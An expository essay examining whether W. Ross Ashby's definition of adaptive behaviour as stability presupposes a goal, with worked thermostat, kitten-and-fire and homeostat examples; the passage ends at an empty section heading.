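# Does Ashby's account of adaptive behaviour presuppose a goal?

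## The question and the terms it needs

Adaptive behaviour is behaviour that suits an animal to its surroundings. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist, wanted to know how a brain could produce it if a brain is a machine. His recurring example in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) is a kitten and a fire. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it as if it were a mouse. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer if the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Ashby preferred this example to a laboratory experiment because everybody knew it and no small technical flaw could discredit it.

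Most people would say that the cat's behaviour has changed for the better, but "better" is hard to explain under Ashby's assumptions. He assumed that living matter obeys the same laws as other matter and that an animal in a given condition can do only one thing next. If so, the kitten that burns its paw and the cat that warms its back both do exactly what their nerves and muscles compel them to do, and a physicist could describe both completely without using the word "better". Ashby first defined "better" as "survival-promoting". Later in the book he proposed that behaviour is adaptive when it keeps certain variables of the body, such as skin temperature, within limits. He meant this definition to avoid any reference to purpose, and the question is whether it does.

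Ashby argued that the improvement in a trained animal's behaviour is not just an increase in activity and cannot be found in any single part of the brain. A car with a full tank and no driver is very active, but it will probably be wrecked sooner than a parked one. To show why no single part of the brain contains the improvement, Ashby described an engine-driver who has learned to close the throttle at a red light by bending his elbow. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens the throttle. The movement and the nerve impulses that produce it are therefore correct only in relation to the cab and the signal, and no neuron has information about either.

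### Two theorists and a suspect idea

Ashby worked in mental hospitals for most of his career. His *Autobiography* (1972), a bare list of dates and posts, lists him as a clinical psychiatrist in London from 1930, then a hospital pathologist in Northampton, and director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester from 1947 to 1959. At Barnwood House he tested the homeostat, a machine that finds stable behaviour by trial and error, in March 1948. He ended his career as a professor at the University of Illinois.

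Donald MacKay's account of goals is the most detailed alternative to Ashby's. It places the goal inside the system, as a standard against which the system compares its present situation. MacKay (1922–1987) moved into brain research from physics. *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*, by DeLashmutt, traces his path from a degree at St Andrews through three years with the British Admiralty to King's College London and then, in 1960, to Keele, where he helped to set up a department of communication and neuroscience. Late in life, in a passage reprinted in Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* (2008), MacKay recalled that during the war he had designed artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors and studied circuits that could provide "goal-directed guidance" for ships, aircraft and missiles. When the first digital computers made headlines as "electronic brains", he felt sure that the brain was not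 a digital computer, and he began to wonder what kind of system it was. He said this was how his brain research began.

The two men knew each other. Both belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club that met from 1949 to 1955 to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Researchers who saw animals as machines had grown wary of purpose well before the club first met. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull complained in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930) that a belief in "disembodied behavior functions or spirits" still influenced the study of human action. He later borrowed an analogy from his colleague Albert Weiss for *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). In the analogy, every raindrop somehow gets to the ocean, and we may call that its purpose, but doing so adds nothing to the fact that it gets there.

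Teleological explanation also raised a worry about time, because it accounts for an act by the end it serves, and the end comes after the act. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people had taken it to imply a cause later in time than its effect. They regretted that scientists had rejected the study of purpose along with backward causation. Suspicion of teleology continued after the 1940s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists four grounds for suspicion that the biologist Ernst Mayr set out in 1988: backward causation, the appeal to a special life-force, the apparent conflict with mechanistic explanation, and the habit of seeing a mind at work where there is none.

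Ashby refused to explain an action by the advantage it would later bring. He held that an animal acts as it does because its physical and chemical nature at that moment allows nothing else. He had a logical reason for this rule as well as a scientific one. He was trying to explain where purposeful-looking behaviour comes from, so an explanation that began from purposes would be circular.

### State, stability and feedback in one thermostat

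A simple thermostat illustrates Ashby's vocabulary. In the gas-heated one he describes, warm water makes a capsule swell, which moves a lever that turns a gas tap. The tap alters the flow of gas, and so the size of the flame that warms the water. Suppose the thermostat is set to 37°C.

A *variable* is any quantity a dial could show, such as the temperature of the water or the flow of gas. A *system*, for Ashby, is a list of variables chosen by an experimenter, not the apparatus itself, which has endlessly many properties, mostly irrelevant. The *state* of the system is the set of values of its variables at one moment, such as 40°C and two litres of gas a minute. The list must include enough variables that the same state is always followed by the same next state. If water at 38°C sometimes warms up and sometimes cools down, the experimenter has left out a relevant variable, perhaps the size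 of the flame, and must add it.

To keep the arithmetic easy, this example uses an idealised thermostat in which the current temperature alone determines what happens next. The gap *e* is the water temperature minus the setting, so *e* = 3 when the water is at 40°C. Once a minute, the thermostat subtracts *k* × *e* from the water temperature, where *k* is the strength of the correction. The next gap is then (1 − *k*) × *e*, so how the gap changes depends on the size and sign of *k*.

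| Strength of correction, *k* | Start | After 1 min | After 2 min | After 3 min | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40°C | 38.5°C | 37.75°C | 37.4°C | creeps down to 37°C |
| 4/3 | 40°C | 36°C | 37.3°C | 36.9°C | overshoots, then settles |
| 3 | 40°C | 31°C | 49°C | 13°C | swings wider and wider |
| −1/2 | 40°C | 41.5°C | 43.75°C | 47.1°C | runs away |

Each row is one path through the system's states. The *field* is the set of all such paths, from every possible starting state, under fixed conditions. Turning the dial to 39°C changes the conditions, and so changes the field. In every row 37°C is a *resting state*, since water that starts there stays there. This does not establish whether water that starts near 37°C also stays near it.

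This is the question of *stability*. In Ashby's example, someone displaces a thermostat from 37°C to 40°C, and its later temperatures stay within limits such as 36°C and 40°C. The second row of the table behaves this way. Any path that starts between 36°C and 40°C stays between them, so the system is stable in that region.

If we instead draw the region from 37°C to 40°C, the water that starts at 40°C leaves it within a minute. Its path is no longer stable, although neither the heater nor the water has changed. Ashby acknowledged that one has to specify a region before discussing stability at all, and that a different region may reverse the conclusion.

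*Feedback* is a circular chain of causes, in which a change in a variable eventually affects that same variable. In the thermostat, the water acts on the capsule, and the capsule acts on the water through the lever, tap, gas and flame. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that engineers used the word in two ways. In the broad sense, it covers any device that returns some of its output as input, including an amplifier that feeds its own signal back to strengthen it. In the narrow sense, it means control by error, where the distance from a goal governs the correction. This is negative feedback, which the first two rows of the table illustrate.

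The last two rows show feedback going wrong. Assembling one component of the thermostat backwards gives the fourth row, where hot water increases the gas supply. Ashby remarked that one then cannot set a limit to the temperature without bringing in new topics such as the melting-point of the solder. In the third row the apparatus still opposes the error but greatly overcorrects. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, it swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. So a loop that opposes error is not necessarily stable. In this toy case the correction has to lie between 0 and 2. In a real thermostat a designer has to get all six links right in relation to one another, and the outcome cannot be predicted from five of them.

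*Homeostasis* is the American physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the way a living body keeps its internal conditions steady. People flush and sweat when they get too hot and shiver when they get too cold, much as the thermostat turns the gas down and up. Ashby gives figures for blood sugar. The tissues starve below about 0.06 per cent glucose, and other harm follows above about 0.18 per cent. At about 0.07 per cent, before the level is dangerously low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. Falling glucose also increases appetite. If the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys pass the excess into the urine. Ashby used the term *essential variables* for quantities like this one, which must stay within limits for the animal to live.

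The bath and the blood are alike in many ways, but nobody chose the blood's limit of 0.06 per cent, whereas somebody chose 37°C for the bath and could have chosen 50°C.

### Four senses of "presupposing a goal"

A critic who says that an account of behaviour presupposes a goal could mean any of four things. These are numbered below, and each number has the same meaning throughout the report.

1. The account cites a future state as the cause of a present act. *Example:* the cat backs away from the fire now because its skin is going to be comfortable a minute from now.
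2. Someone must name a target region before the account's definition applies. *Example:* the path from 40°C to 36°C is stable if the region runs from 36°C to 40°C, and unstable if it runs from 37°C to 40°C.
3. The account assumes that the region is good for the system. *Example:* a physiologist who calls 0.06 to 0.18 per cent glucose "healthy" takes it that the animal is better off inside those limits than outside them.
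4. The system contains something that stands for the target. *Example:* a thermostat has a control at 37°C, and the position of that control helps to determine when the gas flows.

Sense 1 is the one that alarmed the mechanists, and it raises a puzzle about organs as much as about acts. Garson uses the kidney as an example. People say that an animal has kidneys because kidneys filter blood, but a kidney has to exist before it can filter anything. Unless later events can cause earlier ones, the filtering cannot have caused the kidney to exist.

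The other senses assume nothing unusual about time, and a system can have a goal in one of them without having one in another. A pendulum shows the difference between sense 2 and sense 4. When it is pushed to either side, a force draws it back. Ashby imagined a mediaeval scientist who watches this and concludes that "the pendulum seeks the centre". An observer can mark out a region around the centre and call the pendulum stable there. But the pendulum has no dial, and it is hard to point to any part of it that stands for the centre as a thermostat's control stands for 37°C. Ashby wrote that the thermostat's temperature follows the setting, which is "treated as if it were a goal". One of the points in dispute is how far the words "as if" qualify the claim that the setting is a goal.

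Sense 3 is different again. Ashby describes an automatic anti-aircraft gun that picks up radar echoes from the enemy plane and from its own bursting shells, and adjusts its aim to bring the two together. Its designers have given it a target and a way of registering its misses, so it plausibly has a goal in sense 4, but nobody thinks that a hit benefits the gun. Few people would deny that a cat is better off unburnt, but it is much less obvious that anything inside the cat represents the right skin temperature.

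Arguments about purpose go wrong when they shift from one sense of the word to another. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought their contemporaries had done this when they rejected backward causes and assumed they had therefore ruled out purpose. The same shift can favour a mechanist, who shows that every step in a cat's behaviour follows from the step before and concludes that the account contains no goals. This argument does rule out goals in sense 1, but it hasn't addressed senses 2, 3 and 4.

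## Ashby's definition of adaptation as stability

Ashby first proposed the idea in "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium", a short paper of 1940 in the *Journal of Mental Science*. He observed that anyone can recognise adaptive behaviour in a particular case, but that it is hard to define. He suggested replacing the word with a concept from physics, stable equilibrium. A cube resting on one face is in stable equilibrium, because it drops back when someone tips it slightly. Ashby thought that this concept was objective, precise and measurable, and that it avoided the "metaphysical complications of 'purpose'".

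Ashby got from the stability of a cube to the adaptation of a cat in two steps. First, an animal and its surroundings act on each other, so together they form a circuit of causes. Second, after a disturbance, such a circuit may settle down, as a working thermostat does, or run away, as a thermostat does when one part is installed backwards. If the circuit settles, it has a stable equilibrium. Whether an animal is adapted then depends on whether the circuit it belongs to is stable.

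Ashby also argued that any system that persists must be stable. Small disturbances reach every physical body, and a system in unstable equilibrium does not survive them. For example, a cone balanced on its point falls over in the first draught.

This argument has two limits. First, persistence shows stability only against the disturbances that actually occurred, since a cone might stand on its point all day in a sealed room. Ashby later allowed for this when he wrote that survival requires stability "unless the environment is wholly inactive". Second, the argument shows that what persists is stable, but not that whatever is stable is adapted, and a marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable too. In 1940 Ashby left open whether adaptation and stability were fully equivalent, but in 1952 he asserted that they were.

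### The book and its rules

Ashby kept working on the problem during the war. His 196-page booklet *The Origin of Adaptation* is dated 19 November 1941. *Design for a Brain* followed in 1952. He numbered its sections by chapter, so 5/3 is the third section of chapter 5. Section numbers and quotations here follow the corrected 1954 reprint.

For the 1960 second edition, Ashby rearranged the later chapters, gave the homeostat its own chapter and renamed the "absolute system" the "state-determined system". Both terms mean a system whose present state determines its next one. Chapter 5 is still called "Adaptation as Stability". In the new summary, Ashby claims that isolated systems go to equilibrium. In his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Cosma Shalizi, who admires the book, considers this claim overstated. A frictionless pendulum, for example, would swing for ever.

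In section 1/10, Ashby rules out explaining an action by the good it will later do the animal. He also promises there to use no psychological concept unless he can show it in objective form in a non-living system.

The kitten example shows why Ashby thought the banned explanations were circular. Saying that a grown cat moves back from the fire because it will be more comfortable further away assumes that cats tend to do what will make them comfortable. But kittens do not reliably do this, and may walk into the hearth. As a kitten grows up, a connection develops between what it does and what is good for it. Ashby wanted to explain this connection, so he could not also use it as an explanation.

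The ban applies to explanations, and Ashby was more relaxed about descriptions. In 3/14 he tells biologists to view the brain as "a specialised means to survival". In 5/3 he says that each of the body's homeostatic mechanisms is adapted "to its end", and that this end is to keep certain variables within limits. Neither passage cites a future benefit as the cause of a present act, though a strict reader might object to the words "means" and "end". Ashby looked for causes in the past. In 1/3 he says that an animal coughs well because natural selection eliminated animals that were worse at clearing their windpipes. His theory of ultrastability was meant to explain learned behaviour by a comparable history within a single lifetime.

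Later researchers have taken this order of explanation as the point of Ashby's approach. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture for students of adaptive systems, says that Ashby views the organism primarily as a "purposeless machine", so that purposeful behaviour has to be explained rather than assumed. This describes Ashby's method fairly. The method settles the question for sense 1 of presupposing a goal, in which a future state causes a present act, but whether his account presupposes a goal in the other three senses depends on the details of the definition.

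Before giving that definition, Ashby rejected a more obvious one. Psychologists might say that an animal behaves adaptively if it "responds correctly to a stimulus". Ashby objected in 5/2 that this phrase assumes an experimenter who delivers stimuli, whereas an animal in the wild produces many of its own by moving about. He also objected that "correctly" has no meaning unless it means whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do, and he called such a definition useless. He therefore needed a standard that an experimenter could discover by observing the animal.

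### Finding the essential variables

Ashby looked for this standard in the difference between life and death. He remarked that the difference is plain enough, because live and dead horses "fetch quite different prices in the market". But there is no obvious way to mark it in physical terms, since matter and energy are indestructible and a dead horse still consists of both.

Ashby's procedure, in 3/14, is to start members of one species from many different states and record what happens to each. After a large change in some variables, such as cutting a man's hair from four inches to one, the animal soon returns to its usual condition or carries on much as before. After a large change in other variables, the disturbance grows and spreads. If the man's systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. The variables in this second group are also closely linked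 to one another, and Ashby calls them the essential variables. When a rat's pulse falls to zero, for example, one can predict that its breathing will stop, its body will cool to room temperature and bacteria will multiply in its tissues.

The experimenter needs no physiological theory to do this, and two experimenters who disagree can repeat the trial. Ashby admitted that the variables do not fall neatly into two groups. He thought a rough order of importance was enough, because none of his later deductions depended on the exact order.

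How the experimenter recognises the second group is a harder problem. Ashby's test is that the deviations grow until the animal becomes "something very different from what it was originally". But a tadpole dosed with thyroid hormone turns early into a small frog, which is very different from a tadpole and still alive. To exclude this case, the experimenter must already know that becoming a frog does not count as dying. The procedure objectively identifies which changes spread through the animal, but it relies on a prior understanding of which resulting changes count as destroying it.

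Ashby then defined an animal as surviving when its path through the possible states "takes no essential variable outside given limits". Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go outside its limits without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if it can do so harmlessly. He traces this problem to Ashby's treating adaptation and survival as the same thing.

Ashby treats the kitten's skin temperature as an essential variable, and when the kitten scorches a paw, that variable leaves its normal range. Taken literally, his definition of survival implies that the kitten has not survived. The simplest fix is to use two sets of limits, an outer set at which the animal dies and an inner set within which it functions normally. Ashby's wording allows this, since he refers to "given" limits when he defines survival and to "physiological" or "normal" limits when he discusses adaptation.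 But if the two sets differ, observing which animals die can identify only the outer limits.

### Stability belongs to the field

Ashby also needed an exact idea of stability, which he developed in sections 4/2 to 4/8. If a photograph shows a ball rolling down a corrugated surface, halfway between a ridge and a trough, the ball could be called unstable because it has left the ridge, or stable because it is heading for the trough. Ashby resolved this by considering the surface without the ball. Paths lead away from the top of the ridge and towards the bottom of the trough, wherever any particular ball is. Stability is therefore a property of the field, the full set of paths.

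Whether an object is stable also depends on which displacement we consider. A square card balanced on one edge falls if someone pushes its face, but in theory it stays up if someone pushes it along the line of the edge.

This is why Ashby's definition in 4/8 depends only on whether paths that start in a stated region stay in it, as with the thermostat displaced to 40°C. The system doesn't have to keep still, so a thermostat that goes on oscillating around its setting counts as stable as long as the oscillation stays inside the region.

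Stability also belongs to whole systems and not to their parts. Ashby points out in 4/15 that two stable systems may form an unstable one when somebody joins them, and that two unstable systems may form a stable one. The second claim is the more surprising, but a small example is enough to show it. Let *x* and *y* be two quantities that change once a minute. On its own, *x* is multiplied by 1.5 each time, so it goes from 2 to 3 to 4.5 and runs away. On its own, *y* is multiplied by −1.5, so it goes from 2 to −3 to 4.5 in ever wider swings. Now join them, so that each responds to the sum of the two:

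next *x* = 1.5 × (*x* + *y*)

next *y* = −1.5 × (*x* + *y*)

If *x* starts at 2 and *y* at 0, they become 3 and −3 after one minute. Their sum is now zero, so after two minutes both are zero, and they stay there. The same happens from any other starting values.

Ashby had already argued, using the example of an engine-driver who changes sides in his cab, that no nerve impulse is correct or incorrect by itself. We should expect this if adaptation is a kind of stability.

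### The definition

In section 5/3 Ashby proposed that a form of behaviour is adaptive "if it maintains the essential variables… within physiological limits". In section 5/8 he restated this in terms of stability, equating adaptive behaviour with the behaviour of a stable system whose region of stability is the part of the field where all the essential variables have normal values.

The two versions fit together as follows. Let *s* be the state of the animal and its surroundings, and let *E*(*s*) be the values of the essential variables in that state. Let η be the acceptable set, meaning the values of these variables that count as success. The region *R* then consists of the states *s* for which *E*(*s*) lies in η. The animal's behaviour is adaptive if every path that starts in *R* stays in *R*.

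*R* restricts only the essential variables. The animal's position, the tension in its muscles and the state of its surroundings can vary freely, and usually they must. Ashby makes this point in 5/12, where he asks whether constancy or change is the more important feature of living things. He answers that some variables stay constant because others are vigorously active, and that the activity matters only so far as it serves the constancy.

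Ashby's evidence for the definition was a long list of bodily mechanisms of the kind Cannon had studied. The pupil narrows in bright light and widens in dim light, which keeps the light reaching the retina within limits. Breathing quickens when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Saliva softens dry food before it can scratch the mouth. In each case, a disturbance begins to push a variable out of its normal range, and this initial change sets off a process that opposes it. A full justification would mean comparing the definition with all the known facts, which Ashby called "an impossibly large task". He offered enough cases to make the definition plausible and left the reader to think of exceptions. The definition has since become standard in cybernetics. *Adaptation*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, gives it together with Ashby's examples of carbon dioxide,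 the pupil and saliva.

### The kitten and the fire

Ashby applied the definition to his main example, a kitten near a fire, in section 5/6. The first step is to choose the system, which has to include both the kitten and the fire. The kitten's movements change its distance from the fire, the distance changes the heat on its skin, and the heat affects its next movement. These effects form a circuit, and a system that ended at the kitten's skin would leave out part of it. The second step is to pick the essential variable, here skin temperature, and its limits.

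To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the room is at 20°C and the animal's skin temperature is 20 + *h*/*d*, where *h* is the strength of the fire and *d* is the distance from it in metres. Let the acceptable set run from 30°C to 36°C. When the fire has strength 13, an animal one metre away has a skin temperature of 33°C, which is comfortable.

The kitten may ignore the fire and walk to within a quarter of a metre of it, where its skin would reach 72°C. Or it may sit four metres away, where its skin stays at about 23°C. Ashby counts both as failures, because he holds that a kitten which remains cold is no better adapted than one which gets burnt. Strictly, if the kitten starts cold and stays cold, its path never enters *R* and so never leaves it. The definition in 5/3 handles this case better than the one in 5/8, because a kitten that stays cold is plainly not maintaining its skin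 temperature within limits.

The cat adjusts its distance as the fire changes:

| Fire | Strength, *h* | Skin temperature if the cat stays at 1 m | Where the cat moves | Skin temperature after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady | 13 | 33°C | stays at 1 m | 33°C |
| burns low | 6.5 | 26.5°C | 0.5 m | 33°C |
| flares up | 26 | 46°C | 2 m | 33°C |

A cat that never moved would have a skin temperature anywhere from 26.5°C to 46°C. A cat that moves stays at 33°C, except while it is changing places. Ashby wrote in section 5/4 that this narrowing of the range is "the objective form of the mechanism's adaptation". We can measure it by comparing what happens when the mechanism is working to what would have happened without it.

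Ashby could therefore say that the cat's behaviour is homeostatic for skin temperature, whereas the kitten's was not. He pointed out that he reached this conclusion without asking what had happened inside the animal's brain. He also didn't mention anything the cat wants or expects. The word "better", which had seemed out of place in a physicist's description, now refers to a difference between two fields. If we accept the limits, Ashby did what he set out to do, at least for this one example.

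### How far the definition reaches

Ashby thought the same definition covered much more than cats. In 5/5 he compares a thirsty fish, which only has to swallow, with a thirsty antelope, which must search the veldt for a river and a way down to the water. Both keep the water content of the blood within limits, and he saw no point between the two cases where a new principle comes in. He extended the idea to civilised life. A house keeps the air at an even temperature and the skin dry. A car's springs reduce the stresses on its passengers' bones, and its brakes prevent the much larger stresses of a collision. The last example is less convincing, because people who travel on foot are not exposed to the stresses of a high-speed collision.

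Ashby was more persuasive when he used an opponent's example. The psychologist William McDougall had contrasted a billiard ball with a guinea-pig to show what is distinctive about living things. A pushed ball rolls until friction or a cushion stops or deflects it, whereas a guinea-pig put on the grass runs back to its hole and tries to get round anything in its way. McDougall described the animal as persisting "until it achieves its end". Ashby replied that McDougall could hardly have chosen an example that showed the features of stability more clearly. The guinea-pig returns to its hole after a displacement, and its path depends on where it was put down.

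This reply shows that stability can describe what impressed McDougall, but there may be more to the guinea-pig's behaviour than stability, since two different mechanisms could produce the same return to the hole.

In 5/10 Ashby conceded that a stabilising mechanism "promotes, but does not guarantee, survival", because a famine may be too severe or an enemy too quick. This fits poorly with his wording in 5/3, where behaviour is adaptive if it *maintains* the essential variables within limits. Suppose a cat leaps away from a falling coal and the coal hits it anyway. The leap has not maintained the essential variables, but it would be odd to call it unadaptive. Di Paolo's looser definition counts behaviour as adaptive if it "contributes to" keeping the variables within limits. The cat's leap can then count as adaptive, but one has to say what would have happened if the cat had not jumped.

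His most striking doubt, in 5/11, concerns Archimedes. A Roman soldier killed the great mathematician when Syracuse fell in 212 BC. Ashby asked whether we must say that the soldier was better adapted, since his essential variables stayed within their limits and those of Archimedes did not.

Ashby replied that the question "is not easily answered", and narrowed his claim mainly to simpler creatures, although he thought that some human activities could be judged in the same way. He checked the definition for such creatures against a list of all forms of animal behaviour by the biologist S. J. Holmes, who had drawn it up without any thought of stability. Holmes divided adaptive behaviour into the kind that maintains the individual, such as feeding, fleeing and resting, and the kind that maintains the race. Ashby set the second kind aside. For the remaining behaviour of primitive organisms, he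 saw little doubt that we should measure a behaviour's adaptiveness by its tendency to promote the organism's survival.

Ashby's definition excludes a lot of behaviour that most biologists would call adaptive. A bird that risks its life to feed its chicks, for example, makes its own essential variables less secure. Ashby could have included this behaviour by choosing different variables, such as the number of surviving chicks, and defining a region for those. His mathematics would work equally well. But his procedure for finding the essential variables would not have led him to this choice, because a bird can lose all its chicks and remain healthy.

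The other concession, in 5/14, bears more directly on purpose. Ashby describes a stable system that returns to its resting state indirectly. One variable, *x*, moves past its resting value and stays there until a second variable, *y*, has changed, and then comes back. The machine may have moving parts whose shapes block the direct route. An observer who thought the machine was alive might admire the detour and say, "I believe *x* shows foresight."

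Ashby accepts this observer's point of view as one of two reasonable ones. The system can be seen as "blindly obeying the laws of its nature", or as having "a rudimentary skill" because it gets round obstacles and still reaches its resting state. He does not say that one description is true and the other a figure of speech.

The two descriptions make different assumptions. A physicist who follows the machine from one state to the next does not need the word "obstacle", because the blocked route is just one that the system does not take. A part of the machine becomes an obstacle only when somebody treats the resting state as the place to get to. The observer who sees skill has therefore picked out one state as a destination, which is close to sense 2, where someone must name a target before the description applies. Ashby's definition of adaptation is similar because it specifies a region before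 it classifies any behaviour.

Chapter 5 describes the grown cat but not how it developed from the kitten. Ashby ended the chapter by restating the problem of this development in his new vocabulary. He asked what sort of thermostat, if assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it was stable for temperature.

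## How a machine can learn to regulate: ultrastability and the homeostat

A thermostat assembled at random would probably fail at first, because some of its links would be too strong and others would act in the wrong direction. To become stable without a repairman, it would need a way to change the faulty links and stop changing them once they worked. Ashby called a system that does this *ultrastable*. He set out the theory in chapters 7 and 8 of *Design for a Brain* and built the homeostat to test it.

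### Step-functions

The theory relies on variables that stay constant for a time and then jump to a new value, which Ashby called *step-functions*. The electrical resistance of a fuse is low until too much current passes, then suddenly very high. An elastic strand has constant stiffness until somebody stretches it too far and it snaps, when its stiffness drops to zero. Few such changes are instantaneous, but a change counts as a jump if it is very fast compared with the other events the observer is recording.

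The current that blows the fuse and the length at which the elastic snaps are *critical values*. Ashby remarked that breaking is a "common, though despised" property of every machine. Breaking obeys the laws of physics, and it tends to happen when some variable moves far from its usual value. A machine therefore tends to alter its own construction when things go badly wrong, and Ashby's idea was to make use of this.

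A system's field depends on the conditions under which it runs, so when a step-function jumps, one field replaces another. A few step-functions can provide many fields. Twenty step-functions with two values each, for example, have more than a million combinations.

An observer who cannot see the step-functions will see the machine behave in one regular way for a while and then, for no visible reason, in another. Ashby thought this could settle an old dispute about whether animals are determinate or capable of spontaneous change. Both sides may be right if one is talking about all the variables and the other only about those it can observe.

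### Two feedback loops

An ultrastable system contains two feedback loops, which Di Paolo calls "double feedback". The ordinary loop connects the organism with its surroundings, as when a cat's distance from the fire affects its skin and its skin affects its next movement. The switching loop passes through the step-functions. When a variable goes beyond a critical value, a step-function jumps and changes the field, which then determines whether the variable comes back or goes beyond a critical value again.

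Each minute, the idealised thermostat from the first section subtracted *k* times the gap between the water temperature and 37°C, and *k* never changed. Suppose now that *k* is a step-function with critical values at 27°C and 47°C. If the water is outside these limits at the end of a minute, a switch replaces *k* with another value, picked at random from −1/2, 1/2, 4/3 and 3. The water starts at 40°C, and *k* starts at −1/2 because a link was installed backwards.

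| Minute | *k* during that minute | Water at the end | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/2 | 41.5°C | nothing |
| 2 | −1/2 | 43.8°C | nothing |
| 3 | −1/2 | 47.1°C | changes *k* to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 16.8°C | changes *k* to 4/3 |
| 5 | 4/3 | 43.8°C | nothing |
| 6 | 4/3 | 34.8°C | nothing |
| 7 | 4/3 | 37.8°C | nothing |

From then on the gap shrinks to a third of its size every minute, so the water does not reach either limit again and *k* stays at 4/3. The switch has stopped moving only because the water no longer triggers it. No part of the thermostat has compared 4/3 with the other values or registered that it is a good one.

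Ashby's general argument, in 8/4 to 8/7, has the same form. The field changes only when the system's path meets a critical value, and it changes again if the new field also leads to one. The changes can therefore end only with a field in which the path never meets a critical value. If the critical values surround a region, such a path must stay inside it, which is what Ashby meant by a stable path. The system is thus "selective for fields that are stable within the region", although it has no means of recognising stability. He compared this to natural selection, which favours successful animals simply because dead ones cannot breed.

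The argument needs three qualifications. The most obvious is that at least one of the available settings must be stable, which is why Ashby assumed a very large number of settings.

A field may also keep the present path inside the region while neighbouring paths escape from it. Ashby admitted that such fields could survive the process, but replied in chapter 13 that small random knocks would keep moving the system onto different paths, so fragile fields would eventually be lost and robust ones would remain.

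The length of each trial also matters. If the switch had changed *k* to 1/2 at the end of minute 4, the water would have started returning steadily to 37°C. But a minute later it would have reached only 26.9°C, just outside the limit, and the switch would have discarded a good setting. Ashby recognised this difficulty in 11/1. A trial that is too short rejects settings that would have worked, but a longer one may leave time for serious damage.

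### The homeostat

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angles of the four magnets are its main variables. Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The magnet's angle determines the voltage the wire picks up, and this voltage controls the unit's output current. The current goes to the other three units, where it passes through coils that turn their magnets, so all four magnets affect one another. A unit can also act on itself through a fourth coil.

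If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the angles of the magnets from their central positions, and the water provides enough friction, the movement of the first magnet is approximately

rate of change of *x*₁ = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄

and the other three follow equations of the same form. Each *a* gives the strength and direction of one magnet's push on another. For example, *a*₁₂ is positive if magnet 2 pushes magnet 1 the same way as it has moved itself, and negative if it pushes it the opposite way. The centre is always a resting state, since all the pushes are zero there. Whether it is a stable one depends on the sixteen values of *a*. With some sets of values, the magnets return to the centre when somebody displaces them. With others, they swing away from it faster and faster.

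Ashby could set these values by hand or have four stepping switches set them, one for each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the values from a published table of random numbers, so the settings did not follow any plan of his. A unit's switch moved only when its magnet had turned about 45° from the centre, because the current was too weak to close a relay before that point. The switch then moved to the next position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

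The simplest trial used one unit whose output fed back into itself. Ashby reversed the connection, and the magnet moved away from the centre until it passed the critical angle. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back to the centre.

He then connected two units, controlling the effect of magnet 1 on magnet 2 by hand and leaving the return effect to a switch. When he first reversed the hand-controlled link, the system became stable again after one move of the switch. The second reversal took three moves. Before the first reversal, an upward movement of magnet 2 had moved magnet 1 up, but afterwards it moved magnet 1 down, because the switch had compensated for Ashby's reversal of one link by reversing the other.

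The three-unit trial in 9/3 shows the same compensation in a longer circuit. Magnet 1 acted on magnet 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 1. In this table, a plus means that a magnet moves the next one in the same direction, and a minus means that it moves it in the opposite direction.

| | 1 acts on 2 (switch) | 2 acts on 3 (by hand) | 3 acts on 1 (fixed) | A downward push on magnet 1 returns as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
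| At the start | + | + | − | an upward push |
| After Ashby's reversal | + | − | − | a downward push |
| After the switch has moved | − | − | − | an upward push |

The middle row is a vicious circle, in which any movement of magnet 1 reinforces itself. The switch that ended it was connected to the hand control Ashby had turned only through the movements of the magnets.

In 8/10 Ashby describes a trial in which he joined the magnets of two of three stably running units with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, since the new setting had depended on it. This trial is better evidence for the theory than the reversals, because a designer might have planned for a reversed connection, but Ashby did not think of the fibre until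 after he had built the machine.

### The backwards autopilot

Ashby explained what ultrastability adds to ordinary stability by comparing the homeostat with an autopilot. An autopilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to oppose any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot will increase every roll and "persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first. But once the deviation reached a critical value, its switches would start to move, and the first suitable setting would bring the plane level.

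Ashby went too far when he wrote that one could "safely" connect an ultrastable pilot to the ailerons at random, and he never tried it in the air. The homeostat's magnets can swing past 45° any number of times without harm, whereas an aeroplane near the ground might not survive a second wrong setting. Ashby did require, in 9/1, that a living thing's critical values lie well inside the limits that would kill it. This ensures that the search starts before those limits are reached, but doesn't guarantee that it will finish by then.

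### Stentor and the rat

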